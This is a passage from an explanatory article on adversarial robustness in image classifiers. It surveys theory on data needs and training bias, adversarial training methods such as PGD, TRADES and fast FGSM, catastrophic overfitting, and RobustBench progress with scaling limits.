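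In the general case, Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow with the dimension d so that one example is always enough for 99% clean accuracy. Reaching 99% robust accuracy at a budget of ε then takes on the order of ε²√d examples. They also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning method is close to guessing under attack.

To see why, suppose an attacker has the same training images as the learner. The attacker computes the best estimate of the pattern from those images, subtracts it from every image of class +1 and adds it to every image of class −1. This removes everything that could be learned from the training images about the difference between the classes, so no learner that used them can tell the classes apart. When there are few training images, the best estimate is close to zero in every value, and the attacker can make these changes within the budget.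 With more images, the estimate grows until it exceeds the budget.

Although this is a negative result about small datasets, it also shows that a learner who averages enough clean images becomes robust without ever seeing an attack. The same may not hold for photographs. In the example, each value of the pattern is four times the attacker's budget, so the useful patterns are also robust. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that photographs also contain useful patterns smaller than the budget, which are not robust, more data would help a model learn those too.

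The gap also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second task in which every value is exactly −1 or +1, as in a black and white picture. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to −1 or +1 undoes any attack with a budget below 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white. Adding a fixed thresholding layer, with no other change to the architecture or training, gave networks close to the best robustness then known on MNIST at a budget of 0.1. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

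Their experiments on real images agree with the theory, although the robust networks were trained on attacks. On CIFAR-10, such a network fit the whole training set even under attack, but it reached only 47% robust accuracy on new images, against 87% clean accuracy. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. A shortage of data therefore limits robustness even in networks trained to be robust.

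### Training can miss a robust network that exists

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example that can be checked by hand. It has d training inputs, half in each class. Each input has a single non-zero value, √d, in a position that no other input shares. With d = 10,000, each input consists of one 100 and 9,999 zeros.

Consider two networks with one hidden neuron per training input. The neurons are ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons for class +1 raise the network's output and neurons for class −1 lower it. If v is the value in a neuron's own position, then

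- in the robust network, the neuron computes v/50 − 1, so it stays silent until v exceeds 50;
- in the fragile network, it computes v/100, so it responds to any positive v.

Both networks output exactly +1 or −1 on every training input. An attacker can change the fragile network's output on an input of class +1 by raising all 5,000 positions that belong to class −1 by 0.04. The neurons for these positions then contribute −0.0004 each, or −2 in total, which lowers the output from +1 to −1. The ℓ2 length of this change is only 2.8. In the robust network, the same change activates none of those neurons, and changing the predicted class takes a change of length at least 50.

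Ordinary training tends to produce fragile networks because they can give the same outputs with smaller weights. An earlier theorem covers networks like these when they are trained on a standard classification loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such a network classifies all its training data correctly, it moves towards a solution that meets the basic mathematical conditions for having the smallest weights that still give every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues proved that every two-layer network meeting those conditions is fragile on their data. For a linear classifier without a bias term, small weights of this kind mean that the decision boundary is far from the training points, but a ReLU network can have such weights even when its boundary is close to them.

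Their theorem requires inputs that are nearly at right angles to one another, and therefore fewer examples than dimensions. It covers robustness only at the training points. The trained network fails under changes of order √(d/m), where m is the number of examples, whereas a robust network would withstand changes of order √d. The network's width makes no difference. In simulations, the result held well beyond the theorem's limits, with up to d^1.5 random training points. Networks with 100 neurons were about as fragile as networks with 8,000.

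*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed the two main limitations. Its data come from k Gaussian clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. A trained two-layer network classifies new examples correctly with high probability once the training set has at least k · (ln d)² examples, which is about 85 per cluster when d = 10,000. A robust network exists that withstands changes of up to √d/8 on new examples, but changes of order √(d/k) can fool the trained network. Near any given example, the robust network is sensitive only to the direction of that example's cluster, while the trained network is sensitive to all k cluster directions, so an attacker can combine small changes along each.

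More data doesn't solve this, because the theorem holds for training sets far larger than any practical power of d. The clean data already contains enough information for robustness, since when the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is robust up to order √d. The attack is the same for every example, apart from its sign, and for every network that training could reach, so it transfers between models, as real attacks often do.

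These results apply to two-layer ReLU networks on artificial data, and nobody knows how much of the fragility of deep image classifiers has the same cause. But the results rule out the general claim that a large enough network trained on enough clean data must become robust.

### Changing the activation function

If the bias of training is the problem, a different network design might change that bias. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) kept almost the same clusters but replaced the ReLU. For an input of length 1, their version multiplies a neuron's ReLU output by cosᵖ⁻¹(θ), where θ is the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. Setting p = 1 gives the plain ReLU, while with larger p a neuron responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights.

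Suppose a class consists of ten clusters at right angles to one another. A neuron pointing at their average has a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.32, with each cluster centre. Under a plain ReLU it responds to all ten, so it can serve the whole class alone. With p = 3 its response falls to a tenth of its plain ReLU value, while a neuron pointing at a single cluster keeps its full response to that cluster. Training therefore favours giving each cluster its own neurons.

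Min and Vidal proved that, with K clusters and centres of length 1, the classifier built on averages fails at changes slightly larger than 1/√K, which is 0.22 for 20 clusters. They also proved that the classifier built on individual clusters withstands changes of almost 0.71, however many clusters there are. That is about as good as any classifier could do, since 0.71 is half the distance between two centres.

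They conjecture, but did not prove, that training reaches these two classifiers when the clusters are tight, the network is wide and the starting weights are very small. In support, they proved a partial result about the early phase of training on exact cluster centres. They also trained networks on ten simulated clusters, and the plain ReLUs learned the averages while those with p = 3 learned the individual clusters.

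The benefit was less clear on real data but still visible. A two-layer network that sorted MNIST digits into odd and even became more robust to a stronger variant of PGD as p rose, with slightly higher clean accuracy, even though its neurons did not learn the individual digits. This is encouraging for robustness from clean data because the training used no attacks. But the networks were shallow and the tasks easy, and Min and Vidal call these experiments preliminary.

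### What billions of images have bought

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, looked at the question from the practical end. They compared 36 existing image models, which had trained on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, by testing them on ImageNet classification. Their attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change, averaged over six kinds of change:

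- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- a semi-transparent pattern of circles laid over the image;
- similar masks made of polygons;
- objects cut out and pasted onto black or noisy backgrounds;
- noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage;
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the objects.

None of these uses the model's gradients, and most are fixed or random changes rather than ones found by searching for the model's weak points. Many also have no size limit and are plainly visible. A model can do well on all of them and still fail completely under PGD. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

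Even on these milder tests, data bought little. The fitted line is

attack success rate = 55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images),

with the rate in percent. Every tenfold increase in data lowers it by about 3 percentage points, so each further gain costs ten times as much data as the last. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, an increase of more than 18,000 times, takes the line from about 36% to 23%. Extrapolating separate lines to zero, Zimmerli and colleagues arrive at 263 trillion images for datasets that don't come from web crawls and 7.65 quadrillion for those that do.

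Much of this small gain may come from model size rather than data, because models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a gain of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in parameters. The four DINOv2 models show the effect of size because they were all trained on the same 142 million images. The success rate of the circle masks fell from 60% on the smallest model, with 23 million parameters, to 13% on the largest, with 1.1 billion.

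The choice of images also seems to matter. DINOv2's images were carefully selected, and its largest model had the lowest overall rate of all 36, at 10.3%. The best SigLIP models, trained on about 155 times as many images from the web, came close. However, the two families also differ in their training methods, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of selection. CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, allow a cleaner comparison. Among those with the same architecture, one trained on 400 million images had an overall rate of 27.1%, and one trained on 2.5 billion images chosen in a similar way had 24.3%. A third, trained on 2 billion images that had passed a quality filter, had 24.0%. It resisted colour changes much better than the other two but did worst under the heaviest circle mask, perhaps because the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

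Zimmerli and colleagues also trained directly on the altered images. They took ResNet50, an older classifier with 26 million parameters, and trained it for three more passes through ImageNet with polygon masks over half of the images. The retrained versions handled shapes that were not in their training data well. Masks made of pentagons fooled the original model 38.7% of the time and 20-sided ones 46.8%, but both fooled every retrained version less than 16% of the time. Masks twice as opaque as those in training did little extra damage. However, a version trained on one colour scheme did clearly worse on others, and training on two schemes only partly closed the gap. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 80% to between 75% and 77%.

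## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training generates new attacks against the network throughout training, so that each one targets the network's current weaknesses. The polygon masks in the last experiment, by contrast, did not depend on what the network had learned. Researchers have trained networks this way, with attacks generated during training, since 2014, and the version that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 is still the standard.

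### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on clean images. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the loss on image x, with label y, after the most damaging permitted change δ. E is the average over images, and the outer part selects the weights that minimize this average. Suppose one set of weights gives an average loss of 0.1 on clean images and 4.0 under the worst attack, and another gives 0.3 and 0.9. Ordinary training would select the first set because it minimizes loss on clean images, while adversarial training would select the second because it minimizes loss under attack.

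The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, so a loss below 0.69 means that this probability is above one half. An exact solution to the inner problem would give the true worst-case loss on an image. If that loss were below 0.69, it would guarantee that no permitted change can make the model misclassify the image.

### One training step

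In practice, PGD stands in for the inner maximum. Each step of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, for example 128 of them.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every image, starting from a random point within the budget. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255.
3. Run the network on the attacked images and compute the loss against the original labels.
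4. Hold the attacked images fixed, compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.

After the weights are updated, the attacked images are useless because the new weights have different weak points. One random start per image is enough in each pass through the data, since the image gets a new start in the next pass.

Step 4 treats the worst change as fixed, even though it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, because ReLU networks have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes what can go wrong when several changes are equally damaging. Suppose two changes to an image both give a loss of 1.0. An update against the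 first might lower its loss to 0.9 but raise the loss from the second to 1.2, which makes the worst case worse. Stopping the attack too early can also send the update in the wrong direction, according to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023).

These problems don't seem to stop training from working. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the network has to be large enough. Their smallest networks gave every image the same label when trained on PGD attacks, even though they could learn the task from clean images.

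### Why the method gives no guarantee

Because PGD can miss the worst change, a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes a network that still classified a handwritten eight correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts, with a budget of 0.1. An exact solver then found a change within the same budget that made the network classify the eight as a two.

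Exact solvers can also show how far off PGD is on average, at least for small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) introduced a solver that, given enough time, finds either an adversarial example or a proof that there is none. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used this approach on a small MNIST network that they had trained on PGD attacks. At a budget of 0.1, its accuracy was 97.66% under PGD and 96.7% when checked with the solver. The gap is small, but they did not run the solver at 0.3, the budget used in training, because it would have taken too long.

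*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) points out that even a perfect search for the highest loss can miss an adversarial example. With three classes, for example, one change to the input might give the correct class a probability of 0.34 and the others 0.33 each. The answer is still correct, but the loss is 1.08. Another change might give the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.50, which makes the answer wrong with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss would select the first change and miss the adversarial example.

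### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the clean loss be log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), which is small when the score w·x is large and has the correct sign. An attacker who can change each input by ε can lower y w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. The worst-case loss is therefore

log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)).

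Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula in 2014. In this case, FGSM finds the exact worst change, because the gradient's signs are the same everywhere within the budget.

The formula shows why adversarial training drops fragile patterns. Suppose a classifier has two inputs. The strong one is +1 for class +1 and −1 for class −1, and the weak one is +0.02 or −0.02 in the same way. Both predict the label perfectly. If both weights are positive, then y w·x on a clean example is

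w₁ + 0.02w₂,

so ordinary training raises both weights. With a budget of 0.03, the worst case is

(1 − 0.03)w₁ + (0.02 − 0.03)w₂ = 0.97w₁ − 0.01w₂.

The attacker can barely change the strong input but can flip the sign of the weak one. On attacked training examples, the weak input therefore indicates the wrong class, so training lowers w₂ to zero. A negative w₂ would be even worse, because the attacker would then raise the weak input from 0.02 to 0.05.

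A single weak input makes little difference, but many of them can dominate the score. Suppose there are 10,000. Ordinary training that starts from zero keeps the weights proportional to the inputs, so if the strong input has a weight of 1, each weak input has a weight of 0.02. The clean score is then 1 + 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 5, of which the weak inputs supply 4. But the attacker can lower the score by 0.03 × (1 + 10,000 × 0.02) = 6.03, to −1.03, which makes the answer wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong input has a clean score of 1, and the attacker can lower it only to 0.97.

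Dropping the weak inputs does not reduce clean accuracy here because the strong input is always right. If it were sometimes wrong, clean accuracy would fall, as Ilyas and colleagues predict. Allen-Zhu and Li's feature purification is a similar process inside the hidden neurons.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles L1 weight decay, a common penalty that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. In adversarial training, however, the term is inside the logarithm. Once the model classifies the attacked input correctly by a large margin, the loss is nearly flat and the term barely shrinks the weights, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking them. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore regard L1 weight decay as the more pessimistic of the two.

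Training can be slow even when the attack is exact. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied gradient descent on this worst-case loss for data that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. They proved that the weights turn towards the direction with the largest margin after the worst attack, which is generally different from the direction ordinary training finds. After t steps, the remaining error in direction shrinks like ln ln t / ln t. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion. They also found that for any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss is still well above its minimum after that many steps.

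### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

PGD training uses only attacked images, so it has no direct way to favour clean accuracy over robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts: images that the model gets wrong without any attack, and images that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each:

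L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + δ)).

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the classes. The first term is the ordinary clean loss. The second measures how far an attacker can move the probabilities away from those on the clean image, and β is its weight, which the original paper writes as 1/λ. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

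Suppose that network A gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 under attack, while network B gives it 0.7 and 0.6. PGD training sees no difference between them, because both have a loss of 0.51 on the attacked image. TRADES does distinguish them:

| Network | Clean loss | Change under attack, D | Total with β = 1 | Total with β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
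| A | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Raising the weight shifts the advantage from the network that is more confident on clean images to the one whose answer changes less under attack. A very high weight favours a network that gives every image the same answer, since no attack can change that answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising the weight β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6%.

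The training loop is much the same as before, except that PGD now increases D instead of the loss against the label. D and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so Zhang and colleagues add a tiny amount of random noise to the image before running PGD. The second term needs no labels, so TRADES can also use unlabelled images.

One weakness is that the second term penalizes changes to the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. *Robust Alignment* (2026) makes this criticism and describes a later method, MART, that treats correctly and incorrectly classified images differently.

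### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the repeated steps of PGD. Attacking each training image with a single step of FGSM, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, takes less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that it gave no resistance to PGD when larger perturbations were allowed. They attributed this to label leaking, in which the network can learn to recognise the correct label from the perturbation because FGSM uses that label to compute it.

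Wong and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 with a small change, starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. They tested several versions on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
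| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

They named the failure in the first and fourth rows catastrophic overfitting. The network first becomes fairly robust, but then its accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero while it remains robust to the attack used in training.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one such collapse. Within one pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The cosine similarity between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random nearby point also fell, from 0.95 to 0.05.

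When the gradient changes this quickly, FGSM's single step no longer finds a damaging change. Suppose raising a pixel by 4 would triple the loss, but raising it by 8 would leave the loss lower than before. FGSM raises it by 8 and does no harm, while PGD moves in steps of 2 and stops near 4. A network can therefore lower its training loss by bending the loss surface this way, without becoming more robust, so training itself can cause gradient masking.

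This also explains why the random start helped. It mainly makes the average change smaller, and the gradient is more reliable over shorter distances. Wong and colleagues thought it worked by showing the network a wider variety of attacks, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion got almost the same robustness from FGSM with no randomness and a smaller step of 7/255 (45.35%, against 45.60% with the random start, when they stopped both runs early). The random start only prevents the collapse at smaller budgets, since training still collapsed at 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which penalises the network when nearby gradients point in different directions. It prevented the collapse but made FGSM training about three times slower.

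In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) studied why training doesn't recover from catastrophic overfitting. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of them. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed robust. Pan then blended the averaged weights with the collapsed ones in different proportions. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout, although robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Because the loss hardly changes, gradient descent does little to move the network back toward the robust weights.

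In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation closer to label leaking. They compare the FGSM perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a pattern planted in the training data that a model learns to respond to. In one run, the final network classified 76.62% of FGSM images correctly and none of the PGD images. When they added a loss term that encourages perturbations to differ from the average for their class, the final network had 33.99% accuracy under ten-step PGD. This fits the idea that a pattern shared by a whole class reveals the label, and it is compatible with Pan's account of why the network doesn't recover.

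Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever robustness drops sharply. This fails for plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifts too, so Pan combined it with penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs, much as in TRADES. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the replacement, and none did with it. But detecting the drop requires running ten-step PGD on a set of validation images after every pass through the training data. Three-step PGD is too weak to detect it, since accuracy under that attack rose to 86% during the collapse.

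### What it costs

An ordinary training update needs one gradient computation per image. PGD with seven steps needs seven more to find the attack, so it costs about eight times as much, and ten steps cost about eleven times as much. FGSM costs about twice as much as ordinary training. A method called "free" adversarial training avoids the extra cost per update by showing the same batch several times and using each gradient computation to change both the weights and the perturbation. Wong and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10:

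| Method | Seconds per pass through the data | Passes needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free", each batch shown 8 times | 13.08 | 80 | 17.44 |
| FGSM, random start | 25.36 | 15 | 6.34 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 104.94 | 10 | 17.49 |

The times per pass are close to the expected ratio of 1 to 2 to 8. "Free" training still took as long as PGD overall, because it needed eight times as many passes. None of these methods makes the finished network slower to run.

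Researchers still routinely use PGD training and TRADES. *TASER* (2026), for example, starts from PGD training with ten steps of 2/255 and TRADES with a weight of 6. Plain FGSM and "free" training are now used mainly as baselines, but researchers continue to develop one-step methods. *SORA* (2026) reviews some newer ones that adjust the step size during training or start each attack from earlier perturbations.

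*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same networks and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack in 7,027 seconds. A one-step method called LIET reached 49.99% in 2,605 seconds, and was also within half a point of PGD training on two harder datasets. LIET comes from the same research group as the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful. Another one-step method, NuAT, reached 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, compared with 26.90% for PGD training.

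## How robust has adversarial training made image classifiers, and at what cost?

The 50% robust accuracy in that benchmark is well short of the best results on CIFAR-10. At the standard budget of 8/255, RobustBench gives the original network of Mądry and colleagues a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The leader in April 2026, at 73.71%, was a network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. These entries mark the main steps between the two:

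| Published | Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
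| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first number in a network's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width as a multiple of a basic design. The TRADES entry used a slightly smaller budget of 0.031.

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* found no model from after 2024 on the leaderboard. One entry, MeanSparse, appears to beat the leader with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. It is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added step that suppresses small variations in the internal features. But an adaptive attack that uses a smooth approximation of this step lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the step.

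*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger result that is missing from the leaderboard, with 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. Even this model misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack, on a task with only ten classes.

### Where the gains came from

Many entries on RobustBench use the same network, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much each change contributed. The estimate is rough because most papers changed several things at once.

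Better training methods account for about 14 points. Without extra images, WideResNet-34-10 went from 44.04% with PGD training to 53.08% with TRADES. It reached 56.17% in 2020 with a method that attacks the network's weights as well as its inputs during training, and 58.04% in 2022 with another method.

Extra photographs brought a further large gain. Schmidt and colleagues had predicted that robustness would need more data. In 2019 Carmon and colleagues collected half a million unlabelled photographs, labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and added them to the training set. The clearest measurement comes from two WideResNet-70-16 models in a 2020 paper, where extra photographs raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

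Since 2021 most of the extra images have been synthetic, generated by diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The quality of these images seems to matter more than their number. WideResNet-70-16 reached 64.20% with one million synthetic images and 66.10% with 100 million, but 70.69% with 50 million from a better generator.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images while training a vision transformer, and measured robustness with 40 steps of PGD:

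| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The real photographs are almost dispensable once the generator exists, although the generator itself had to learn from real ones.

Model size is the other main factor. With the same 100 million synthetic images, a small 18-layer network reached 58.50% robust accuracy on RobustBench, WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% and WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%.

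### Robust overfitting

Extra images help partly because adversarial training overfits badly on small datasets, as *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) documented. Throughout training, the networks kept getting better at resisting attacks on the training images. But robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and then declined for the rest of the run. This happened on four image datasets and with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

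This surprised researchers because large networks can usually fit clean training data perfectly without losing test accuracy. Fitting the training set under attack means classifying the whole region around each image correctly. A network can do this by bending its decision boundary around the 50,000 training regions, which does little to help it classify the region around a new image.

The simplest remedy for this overfitting is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues measured robust accuracy on held-out images during training and kept the weights that scored highest. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched nearly all the later improvements on it, including TRADES. Some of the apparent progress in training methods may therefore have come from avoiding overfitting. Other standard remedies, such as stronger weight decay, did no better than early stopping.

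With enough synthetic images, overfitting largely goes away. Wu and colleagues used the final weights instead of stopping early, and their large model's robust accuracy rose from 72.17% to 74.97% when they trained it five times as long.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

If more data and larger models keep helping, more computing power might be enough to remove the remaining errors. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using TRADES with ten-step PGD to train eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic datasets of up to 100 million images. The generators that produced these images varied in quality. This was measured by FID, the distance between the statistics of generated images and those of real ones. A perfect match has an FID of 0, and their best generator scored 1.65.

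They then fitted a formula for the test loss L, which combines clean and attacked performance as TRADES does. For a model with N parameters and D training images,

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

where B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16.

The first term halves with about 18 times as many parameters, and the second halves with about 20 times as many images. E doesn't depend on model or dataset size, and only better images reduce it. A second fit estimates accuracy under PGD from the loss L as roughly 1.26 − 0.75L.

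Their best network has 366 million parameters and trained on about 500 million images, counting repeats. At an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. They add up to a loss of 0.70, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%, close to the measured figure. Making the model and dataset infinitely large would remove the first two terms and raise accuracy to only about 84%. With a perfect generator as well, the loss would be 0.48 and accuracy about 90%.

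According to the formula, earlier record-setting networks were too large for the amount of data they trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images, using the same amount of computation as the previous record-holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

Getting close to the ceiling by scaling alone looks infeasible. They estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips of the time, while their best run used a little over 10²¹. The estimate extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude from a single family of networks, so the exact ceiling is uncertain. A different design or training method could have different constants, and Wu and colleagues' transformer already does slightly better than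 the best WideResNet.

### When the attack changes the right answer

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some attacked images no longer have a clear correct answer. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members classified the attacked versions and then the clean ones. On average, they classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, roughly 25 percentage points lower than for the clean versions. If people got all the remaining test images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

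To find images that no longer matched their original labels, the team added GPT-4 as a fourth rater. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one human rater gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. For 39% of them, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing an attacked horse as a dog. The other 61% were too unclear for people to classify reliably.

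This undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255 doesn't alter the correct answer. The assumption works well for ordinary networks because an attacker can fool them with patterns that people don't notice. Most of those patterns don't fool a robust network, so the attacker has to change the shapes and textures that people also use. Without the invalid images, the best network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the average for people is 96.46%.

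The 90% figure for people is a rough estimate because it comes from three raters on the team that built the network. They also misread about one in nine of these images before any attack, so some were already unclear. AutoAttack's changes were designed to fool the network, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would do against changes designed to fool them.

### Harder datasets and the loss of clean accuracy

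Progress has been slower on CIFAR-100. ImageNet has 1,000 classes but larger images, and its usual budget is only 4/255. The table combines the top models on RobustBench with results from *VanillaBench*, which compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary ones. The last column covers only robust models that could be matched with an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

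| Dataset and budget | Leader's robust accuracy | Leader's clean accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average loss of clean accuracy, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

The top-ranked ImageNet model uses MeanSparse, so its reported robust accuracy may be overstated, as it was for MeanSparse on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) links the strong ImageNet results to larger models, whereas the CIFAR-10 records depended on extra images.

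The averages include many old models. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. Even so, switching from the best ordinary ImageNet model to the most robust one would more than double the error rate on ordinary photographs, from 9% to about 21%.

### An argument that the loss is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a task in which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, however much data it trains on. The two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common. Each example has one strong input, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and many weak inputs, each equal to ηy plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

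With p = 0.95, η = 0.03 and 10,000 weak inputs, a classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time. Averaging the weak inputs works better on clean data. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. But an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak input from 0.03y to −0.03y, which reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. The strong input is safe because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

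A cleverer combination of the inputs can't escape the problem. Consider examples whose strong input is +1 and whose weak inputs point to −1. They can arise in two ways:

- a clean example of class −1 whose strong input happens to be wrong, which is true of 5% of that class;
- an attacked example of class +1 whose strong input is right, which is true of 95% of that class.

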